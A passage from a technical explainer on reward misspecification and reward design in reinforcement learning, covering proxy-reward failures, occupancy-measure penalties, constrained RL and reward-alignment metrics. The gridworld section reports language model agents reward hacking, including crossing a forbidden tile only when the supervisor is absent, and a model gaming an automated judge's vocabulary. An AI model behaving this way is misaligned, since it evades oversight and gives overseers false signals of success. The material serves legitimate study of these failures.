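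If the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees and training starts away from the faces, the true reward always increases until training reaches the first face. Training changes direction at each new face, and the true reward may fall from then on. A fall is less likely when the angle is small and more likely late in training.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the effect of stronger optimisation in small grids, random environments and decision trees, using randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards. They increased the optimisation pressure by reducing how random the policy had to be. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell. Designers don't draw rewards at random, so they can't use this figure to estimate how often their own rewards will fail.

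They also derive a rule for when to stop. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖R‖,

where the distance is between occupancy measures and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector, leaving out any part that affects all policies equally. In the example, θ is 45 degrees and ‖R‖ is √2, so the threshold is 1. The first stretch gains 1.41 per unit of distance and the second only 0.45. The rule therefore stops training at the turn, where y is at its highest. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, probably by mistake.)

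The rule prevented every drop in their experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses so much because it guards against a drop for every possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. If the designer in the example had wanted x, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy, further training would have raised the true reward from 3.3 to 10. The designer also has to know θ, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too small.

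### Is the weight wrong, or the term?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of optimisation pressure in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game, mainly varying the size of the agents' neural networks.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded the average speed of all vehicles. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because highway traffic moved faster, but the stopped cars never reached their destinations, so the average commute became much longer.

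Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward, and for four of these the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. Extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted this change. The proxy and true reward remained positively correlated in most of the simulations, even for trained agents that were exploiting the difference between them.

Pan and colleagues sort the nine proxies by what was wrong with them. Four measured the right things but gave one too little weight, and only one of these four proxies led to a drop. The other five measured the wrong thing, or the right thing in too few places, and four of these led to a drop.

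The two kinds of fault need different repairs. Increasing the weight is enough to fix a bonus of 0.4 for each central cell. For a map with two central cells, the designer needs a different term, such as the lump sum on arrival, because the bonus counts cells but the designer cares about the route. Either repair would work for the bonus of 2.

A designer can tell whether the weight or the term is the problem by training at several weights, each until the policy stops changing. If the preferred behaviour appears and persists at some weight, the original weight was the problem. If the agent collects more of the added reward but never behaves as intended, the term itself is wrong. In the traffic example, a larger weight on average speed would only strengthen the agent's incentive to stop the merging cars. Wahi describes a similar failure with a language model's instructions. A revised prompt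 raised an automated judge's approval rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% because the model had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at identifying defects did not change.

The figures from Pan and colleagues suggest that a wrong term is more dangerous than a wrong weight, but there are too few cases to be sure, and their classification is debatable. One proxy for the epidemic ignored political cost altogether. Pan and colleagues count this as measuring the wrong thing, but it could equally count as a weight of zero. Reclassifying it as a wrong weight would change the tallies to two drops out of five for wrong weights and three out of four for wrong terms.

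A low weight can also look harmless for a while. In the Atari game, the true reward was for staying alive and moving smoothly, but the proxy underweighted smoothness. Pan and colleagues list this proxy as causing no drop, apparently because larger networks did no worse. But when they trained an agent for longer, the true reward rose and then fell. The survival argument implies this pattern for a term that doesn't cover its return gap.

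### Language models in the safety gridworlds

In a newer test, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments from 2017, into text so that a language model could read each grid and choose a move. In some of these environments, the agent trains on an observed reward while a hidden reward measures what the designers want.

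In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also earn reward by stepping on and off a single arrow tile. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile, but the agent loses observed reward for taking it only when a supervisor is present. In two other environments, Island Navigation and Distributional Shift, the observed and hidden rewards are the same.

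Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table compares the largest model's results with what the observed reward favoured.

| Environment | Is the wanted behaviour best under the observed reward? | Result with 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional Shift | Yes | Learned it |
| Island Navigation | Yes | Learned it in one run, but not reliably |
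| Boat Race | Yes, narrowly | Stepped back and forth: observed about 22, hidden near 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | Not when the supervisor is away | Took the shortcut: observed about 40, hidden about 25 |

Budget limits ended the last two runs before training had settled. Çağatan and Zhao blame both failures on poor exploration. They think a language model is competent enough to find a quick source of reward immediately, so it never discovers the safe policy.

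That explanation doesn't fit Absent Supervisor well. The shortcut gives more reward whenever the supervisor is away, so an agent that explored perfectly would take it too. The largest model's observed reward was close to the estimated maximum of 40, which it could hardly have reached if it had often incurred the penalty. It had probably learned to avoid the forbidden tile under supervision and to cross it otherwise. Two of the three runs with 7 billion parameters ended much lower, with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The largest model thus came closer to the policy that maximises its training reward, which isn't the policy the designers want.

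In Boat Race, the observed reward gives the agent little incentive to switch from looping back and forth to completing laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that completed laps without training on the task, averaged 24 on the observed reward and 48 on the hidden one. Switching would therefore add about 2 to the observed reward but nearly 50 to the hidden one.

Island Navigation is a better example of a learner's failure. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, because drowning early avoids the penalty for each further step. Reaching the goal scores far higher, and one run of the largest model learned to reach it. Extra capacity can help when the reward already favours the wanted behaviour.

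Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, all without success:

- GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual actions taken from the same state, led to the same behaviour in both environments where they tested it.
- Prompts that encouraged exploration worked at first, but the model settled on the shortcut in Absent Supervisor as soon as it found it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two made no difference.
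- A small bonus for randomness in the model's output changed nothing, and one ten times larger made its text incoherent.

None of these remedies increases the reward for the preferred behaviour, so their failure in Absent Supervisor is to be expected under the survival argument. The result with exploration prompts is especially informative because the model explored and then took the shortcut anyway.

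In the paper's own figures for Absent Supervisor, the largest model's hidden reward rose from −62.5 before training to about 25 after it, which contradicts the paper's claim that training failed to improve the hidden reward. The observed reward rose more, which opened the gap between the two.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who can't perfect the reward can limit how far training moves the agent from a policy that already behaves acceptably. The KL penalty does this for language models by comparing the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* for comparing occupancy measures instead, which reflect the states each policy visits. A robot that turns left instead of right at the start and then behaves normally has changed only one action, but it may spend the rest of the episode in different places.

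Laidlaw and colleagues regard the definition of Skalse and colleagues as too restrictive. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a trusted policy visits. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. The proxy can be badly wrong for states and actions that the trusted policy rarely visits, and strong optimisation may lead the agent to them.

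Their method maximises

proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the trusted policy, and χ² is the sum, over all states and actions, of the squared difference between the two policies' frequencies divided by the trusted policy's frequency. Doing something that the trusted policy almost never does therefore incurs a very large penalty. A higher correlation makes the penalty smaller.

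We can illustrate the penalty with the two-route example by treating each episode as a single choice between route A, route B and loitering, with a bonus of 2 for each central cell and true damage of 1 for each wall cell. If the trusted policy takes the two routes equally often and loiters once in 1,000 episodes, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is about 0.88, and λ is about 1.43.

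| Policy | Proxy return | True return | Proxy return minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 7.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Always route A | 4 | −1 | 2.6 |
| Always route B | 10 | 1 | 8.6 |
| Always loiter | 22 | −11 | −23.3 |

Loitering scores much higher than route B without the penalty. Adding the penalty makes route B score higher, because always loitering incurs a penalty of 45 and always taking route B incurs only 1.4. However, the best mixture of behaviours under this objective still loiters in about 1% of episodes.

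A KL penalty grows more slowly than a √χ² penalty as a behaviour becomes rarer under the trusted policy. In this example, the KL divergence for always loitering is log 1,000, or 6.9, while √χ² is 31.6. If the trusted policy loitered once in a million episodes, the two figures would be 13.8 and 1,000. Laidlaw and colleagues report that penalties on occupancy measures led to higher true reward than penalties on action probabilities in all their test environments. They also report that χ² was less sensitive than KL to the choice of weight.

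Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more cautious approach. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and look for the policy that does best under the worst of them. Let P be a policy's average proxy reward, rescaled so that the trusted policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The improvement in true reward over the trusted policy is then at least

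r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²),

measured in standard deviations of the true reward. For always taking route B, P is 0.98 and χ² is 1.00. This guarantees an improvement of 0.78 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points, and the actual improvement is 1.0. For always loitering, the formula allows a loss of 11 points, which is exactly what happens.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in five environments. Their method optimises the worst case directly, so it should have some advantage on that measure. They also report higher average returns and less variation across a wide range of correlations.

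Both methods depend on knowing r, and a small change in the trusted policy can change r a lot. If the trusted policy loitered in 2% of episodes instead of 0.1%, the correlation in the example would be slightly negative and neither guarantee would apply. Wahi similarly points out that distance alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a system is, because an exploit may lie close to the starting policy. An exploit can appear even without training. If the designer samples 1,000 episodes from the original trusted policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy return, it will be a loitering episode 63% of the time.

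A penalty that is too strong also preserves whatever the trusted policy does, whether or not the designer likes it. Suppose the trusted policy was trained on the task reward alone, and takes route B once in 1,000 episodes and route A otherwise. Always taking route B would then give the same √χ² of 31.6 that loitering did. If the designer kept λ at 1.43, the penalty would be 45, far more than the 6 points of proxy return that route B adds, and the robot would stay on route A. The formula would avoid this by setting λ to zero, because the proxy and the true reward are perfectly correlated when the trusted policy only takes these two routes. But a designer who can't measure the true reward may have to tune λ by hand. A mistake in λ would do less harm if the trusted policy often took route B, perhaps because it was learned from recorded demonstrations.

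## What works better than tuning the weights by hand?

Designers usually find reward weights by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, change a weight and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward this way.

The search gets much harder as the designer adds requirements. Ubisoft's researchers showed this with an agent that had to reach a goal in a small arena. They wanted it to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The reward subtracted a penalty whenever the agent broke a requirement. For each penalty, they tried seven weights between 0.1 and 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination.

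| Requirements | Combinations tried | Agents that met them all and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

As with the bonus for central cells, each weight works only within a certain range. The last search doesn't prove that no weights work for three requirements. Seven values per weight make a coarse grid, which may have missed weights that work, and an agent may have learned badly from a good reward. A designer can't tell from the 343 training runs which explanation is correct.

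### Weights that suit one learner

Even a successful search may find a reward that works only with the algorithm used to test it. Booth and colleagues studied this in a grid world called Hungry Thirsty. The agent's goal is to be not hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

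They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed during training. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. Knowing how well a reward worked under one setting was therefore almost no help in predicting how well it would work under the other. With a smaller set of 107 rewards, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 in comparisons between four algorithms.

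Some of this is expected. The discount factor helps determine which policy is best, so a reward that is right at 0.8 can be wrong at 0.99. The score also covers all of training, so rewards that agents learn from slowly score lower. But the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, and changing it changed the ranking almost as much.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same grid world. Most of the rewards (83%) made the right behaviour optimal when food and water were in adjacent corners. But 53% failed when the food and water were in opposite corners, so these rewards did not encode the task.

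One expert reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good. The resulting reward function gave 0.3 for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the highest-scoring policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Of the 30 experts, 83% talked about reward as a score for how good each state is, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. An agent that steps back and forth between central cells to collect a bonus exploits the same oversight.

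Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked at least in the easy layouts, 68% also overfitted their reward, meaning that they passed over one that worked better with another algorithm. Booth and colleagues counted an expert as overfitting if any earlier reward beat the final one by 20,000 fed steps with any of three standard algorithms, which is a low bar because training lasted a million steps. But some differences were much larger. One expert discarded a reward that gave 138,092 fed steps with a standard algorithm and submitted one that gave 1,031. The study used a single small grid world, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

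### Stating a limit instead of a weight

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer states how often something may happen, and training searches for the weight. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π), subject to C_k(π) ≤ d_k for every requirement k.

J(π) is the expected task return, C_k(π) measures how often the policy breaks requirement k, and d_k is the limit. Ubisoft's researchers use events that either happen or don't on each step, so a limit is a frequency, such as "in lava on at most 1% of steps". To require a behaviour, the designer limits how often it is absent, so "look at the marker 90% of the time" becomes "look away on at most 10% of steps".

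Each requirement has a multiplier, λ_k, which acts as the weight of its penalty. Training alternates between two updates. First, the policy learns from

task reward − (λ₁ × event 1) − (λ₂ × event 2) − …

Then each multiplier changes according to how far the policy is from the limit:

new λ_k = max(0, λ_k + η(C_k − d_k)),

where η is a small step size. If the agent breaks a limit, the multiplier rises and the penalty grows. If the agent stays below the limit, the multiplier falls and the task reward regains influence.

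The two-route example illustrates this with a limit of 2 wall cells per episode on average. As with the earlier wall penalty, route A returns 4 − 5λ and route B returns 2 − λ. The table uses η = 0.08 and assumes the agent finds the best route after each change to λ.

| Update | λ | Route A | Route B | Route taken | Wall cells minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | A | +3 |
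| 2 | 0.24 | 2.80 | 1.76 | A | +3 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.60 | 1.52 | A | +3 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 1.28 | B | −1 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.36 | B | −1 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 1.20 | 1.44 | B | −1 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 1.60 | 1.52 | A | +3 |

After update 7 the cycle repeats, so the agent takes route A a quarter of the time. It averages exactly two wall cells and a task return of 2.5. A designer who always wants route B should set the limit to 1. The multiplier then rises past 0.5 and stops, because route B meets the limit exactly. The designer doesn't need to know the return gap or the range of weights that works.

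But the designer needs to know what is achievable. Both routes enter at least one wall cell, so a limit of 0.5 would force the agent to miss the goal in half its episodes.

Ubisoft's agents had a similar problem. They could satisfy any one of five requirements and still do the task, but with all five at once, an agent learned to satisfy every requirement and never reached the goal. To change this behaviour, the agent would have had to break some limits temporarily, which the growing multipliers prevented. The researchers solved this by adding a sixth constraint that required the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. (Microsoft's minimum task reward protected the wall-avoiding agent's task in a similar way.) Learning was fastest when the multiplier for the success constraint also raised the weight of the ordinary task reward, which rewards every bit of progress towards the goal.

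They also had to stop the multipliers from growing without limit. In one test they required the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The multiplier kept rising until training collapsed, and the agent did not recover when they replaced the requirement with a feasible one. They fixed this by rescaling the multipliers so that the multipliers and the task's weight always sum to 1.

With both changes, the agent satisfied all five requirements and reached the goal after 10 million steps of training. The search over 343 combinations used about 100 times as many steps in total, on only three of these requirements, and found no combination that worked. The comparison isn't entirely fair to hand-tuning, since each agent in the search trained for only 3 million steps. The method also worked with four requirements in a much larger world with buildings, mountains and jump pads, although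 training there took up to 50 million steps.

### Constraints for driving models and language models

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combine multipliers with GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. GRPO's standardisation causes a difficulty. If the designer adds the weighted rewards first and then standardises the total, the effective weight of each term is

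multiplier × (term's standard deviation) / (total's standard deviation).

If four of eight answers are correct and one breaks a limit, the standard deviations are 0.5 for correctness and about 0.33 for the limit. With equal multipliers, correctness then has 1.5 times as much influence as the limit. The rarer the violation, the less its multiplier counts, and changing one multiplier also changes the influence of the other terms. Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise each term separately before applying the multipliers. Leng and colleagues found that separate standardisation can magnify trivial differences in length, but this is less of a problem for a yes-or-no event such as breaking a limit.

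The main test used a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path from camera images. The researchers set targets of 99% for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying within the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The rest of the reward covered progress, comfort and similar matters. The table gives scores on real driving scenes, and a score of 1 is best.

| Training | No at-fault collision | In drivable area | Progress | Overall |
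|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Fixed weights chosen from earlier results | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Multipliers with GRPO | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| Multipliers with PPO | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 |

With fixed weights, the model made more progress but drove less safely than before, even when staying in the drivable area had 80% of the total weight. With multipliers, the model made less progress but drove more safely. The researchers also tried the benchmark's overall score as the reward. That score drops to zero after any serious violation, much like the strict gates for language models, and the model trained on it scored only 0.612.

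The constrained model still missed its targets, reaching 92.8% for the drivable area instead of 99%, and only 83% on harder synthetic scenes. Training can adjust a multiplier only in response to violations in the training scenes, so a model that meets a limit there may still break it in new scenes. PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate returns, did slightly better overall on the synthetic scenes (0.536 against 0.516).

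The same paper applies the method to school mathematics problems and reverses the usual roles of accuracy and length. It maximises a reward for short answers and treats correctness and two aspects of format as constraints. The comparison method, GDPO, also standardises each reward separately but has no multipliers.

| Model size | GDPO: correct | GDPO: tokens | Constrained: correct | Constrained: tokens |
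|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9% | 297 | 71.2% | 293 |
| 3 billion | 77.0% | 330 | 80.2% | 350 |
| 7 billion | 76.8% | 127 | 88.7% | 257 |

The smallest model is the clearest evidence for the method, because it gained eight percentage points without writing longer answers. The largest model gained more, but its answers were twice as long, so GDPO might have come close to that gain with a weaker preference for brevity. PPO with multipliers was slightly more accurate at that size (89.1%), with answers of 328 tokens.

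### What a limit on an average allows

A limit of 1% also allows the agent to break the requirement 1% of the time. In a small grid world with lava, Girgis and colleagues found that violations rose towards the limit under their method but stayed near zero when the total was standardised. They consider this an advantage of their method, because an agent that uses its allowance can do better at the task. A designer who would prefer no violations might disagree.

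Limiting the average also doesn't control how the violations are spread across episodes. An agent that is allowed to spend 1% of its steps in lava could avoid it in most episodes and walk through it in a few. The limit doesn't hold during training either, because the multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded it. Ubisoft's researchers accept this because they want to shape the final behaviour of game characters. It would matter more for a robot that learns in a real building.

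The best policy under such a limit may have to be random, as in the table above, where the agent takes route A a quarter of the time. The same is true of the three policies that a weighted sum could not balance, which scored (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) for task and style. If the designer requires an average style score of at least 4, the best solution is to use the (10, 0) policy in 60% of episodes and the (0, 10) policy in the other 40%, which averages 6 for the task and 4 for style. The balanced policy scores only 4 for the task, so the constraint doesn't select it either.

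The balanced policy would be the best choice if every episode needed a style score of 4. To learn to follow such a rule, the agent has to know how much of the style it has shown so far, which is the kind of memory a reward machine supplies. Ubisoft's agents had part of this memory, because they could observe how often each event had occurred in the current episode.

A constraint also can't fix a bad measurement. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, requiring a minimum average speed would have encouraged cars to stop on the ramp, just as the original reward did. If a constraint limits how frequently something happens, the agent can meet it by adding steps. Route B enters one wall cell in eight steps, or 12.5%. If the limit is 10% of steps, the agent can meet it by taking two extra steps in the centre while still entering the wall cell.

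### Changing the choices of a trained agent

Multipliers still require training, and a designer may already have an agent that does the task well but not in the preferred way. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) adjusted a trained agent's choices as it acted, without retraining it. They tested this on ten text-based games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, where players choose between written options and can earn points by lying, stealing or killing.

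For each kind of bad behaviour, they trained a classifier to recognise it in a scene and a proposed action. The classifiers learned from other games and were right about 89% of the time on average. Their outputs become a second set of action probabilities, which the method mixes with the agent's own:

final probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability.

If the agent would kill a guard with probability 0.9 and the classifier gives that action 0.2, setting α = 0.5 averages the two to 0.55. The designer can change α at any time.

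The table includes an agent whose training already discouraged harmful actions by lowering the estimated value of any action that a classifier flagged. Points are a percentage of the maximum. The last two columns are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
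| The same, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| The same, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Discouraged during training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |

At α = 0.5, the agent lost nearly half of its points while reducing violations to the level of random choice. The agent discouraged from violations during training reduced them almost as much and lost only two points. On these totals, retraining is the better choice if the designer can do it.

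The loss of points probably comes from the mixing rule. In a scene where no option is harmful, a classifier spreads its probability fairly evenly across the options. With α = 0.5, about half of the agent's choices in such a scene are then made without regard to the game. The training-time method changes only the actions that a classifier flags. A test-time method could do the same, but Mujtaba and colleagues did not test that variant.

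Test-time shaping looks better when the designer cares about one behaviour. Each adjusted agent targeted a single kind of violation, and the totals given earlier are averages over these agents. Deception fell from 142 to 79 at α = 0.5, compared with 98 for the agent discouraged during training. Killing fell from 162 to 101 at α = 0.5 and to 50 at α = 1.

Targeting one behaviour can encourage another. Killing and physical harm tended to move in the opposite direction to deception and spying, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. Mujtaba and colleagues also used the method to increase violations by agents that had been discouraged from them during training. These agents then committed more violations, in some cases nearly as many as the agent trained for points.

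### Checking a reward before training on it

A designer can catch some mistakes without training an agent. Knox and MacGlashan described such checks in 2024. One tests whether the returns of a few possible outcomes rank them as a person would.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Knox and MacGlashan's example of a self-driving car. Suppose a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50, which seems a sensible order. A car that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time then has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, even though most people would rather leave the car parked.

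With the same numbers, driving beats parking as long as the probability of a crash is below 10/60, or one in six. To make parking better whenever the risk exceeds one in 10,000, the designer would have to set the return for a crash to about −100,000. Few people would guess that number by thinking about how bad a crash feels compared with a safe trip.

According to Muslimani and colleagues, these checks establish only whether a reward is misaligned, not by how much. Their own measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, gives a score between −1 and 1. It is Kendall's tau again, this time between a person's ranking and the reward's:

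(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The driving example has four outcomes and therefore six pairs. Only the risky trip and staying parked are in opposite orders in the two rankings, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

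In the next table, the coefficient scales the bonus for central cells. The designer prefers route B to route A, and either route to loitering in the centre until the last moment.

| Bonus per cell | Route A | Route B | Loitering | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 3.6 | −3.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 22 | −0.33 |

The coefficient identifies the bonus that works only because the comparison included loitering. If the designer had compared just the two routes, the bonus of 2 would also have scored 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using varied examples, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. The coefficient also weights every pair equally, so a score of 0.67 can hide a mistake as serious as the one in the driving example.

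Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Neither does potential-based shaping, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states and the problem has no fixed end.

### Does the coefficient help people?

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners repeatedly tried to pick the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They saw 12 trajectories ranked by a "domain expert". They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time with only the rewards, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with an additional chart. They also found the task less demanding.

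Muslimani and colleagues, however, generated the ranking from the number of steps without hunger rather than from a human expert's judgement, and they used the same measure to decide which reward was better. The coefficient therefore nearly gave participants the answer. Even so, the result shows that 12 good examples contain enough information to choose between two rewards, and that experienced people often fail to extract it by eye.

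*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, again with 11 practitioners. Participants had to choose all eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft between two flags. This time a person, one of the researchers, had judged 148 pairs of video clips. All participants saw the return of each clip under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient.

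Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The 20% figure has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible with five people only if one reward worked nearly every time and the other four hardly ever did. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but one more successful reward in the smaller group would have changed that result. Tuning was also still slow, averaging 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without it.

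The researchers therefore had a program choose the weights that best fit the 148 judgements, using a smooth version of the coefficient. Agents trained on these weights landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as agents trained on weights that people had tuned using the coefficient. Agents trained on the simulator's standard reward landed on the pad 100% of the time.

They also used this method to learn driving styles in *Gran Turismo 7*. It used 118 comparisons between recorded races to set two weights, one for overtaking and one for collisions. For a timid style, it reduced the overtaking reward from 0.5 to zero and raised the collision penalty from 0.5 to 2.4. These cars overtook less, collided less and left the track less often than cars trained on the standard reward, and they finished in significantly worse positions. For an aggressive style, it raised the overtaking reward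 to 2.7 and removed almost all of the collision penalty. These cars collided and left the track more often, but they did not finish significantly higher than cars trained on the standard reward. The researchers suggest that spins and trips onto the grass cancelled out any time the cars gained by driving aggressively.
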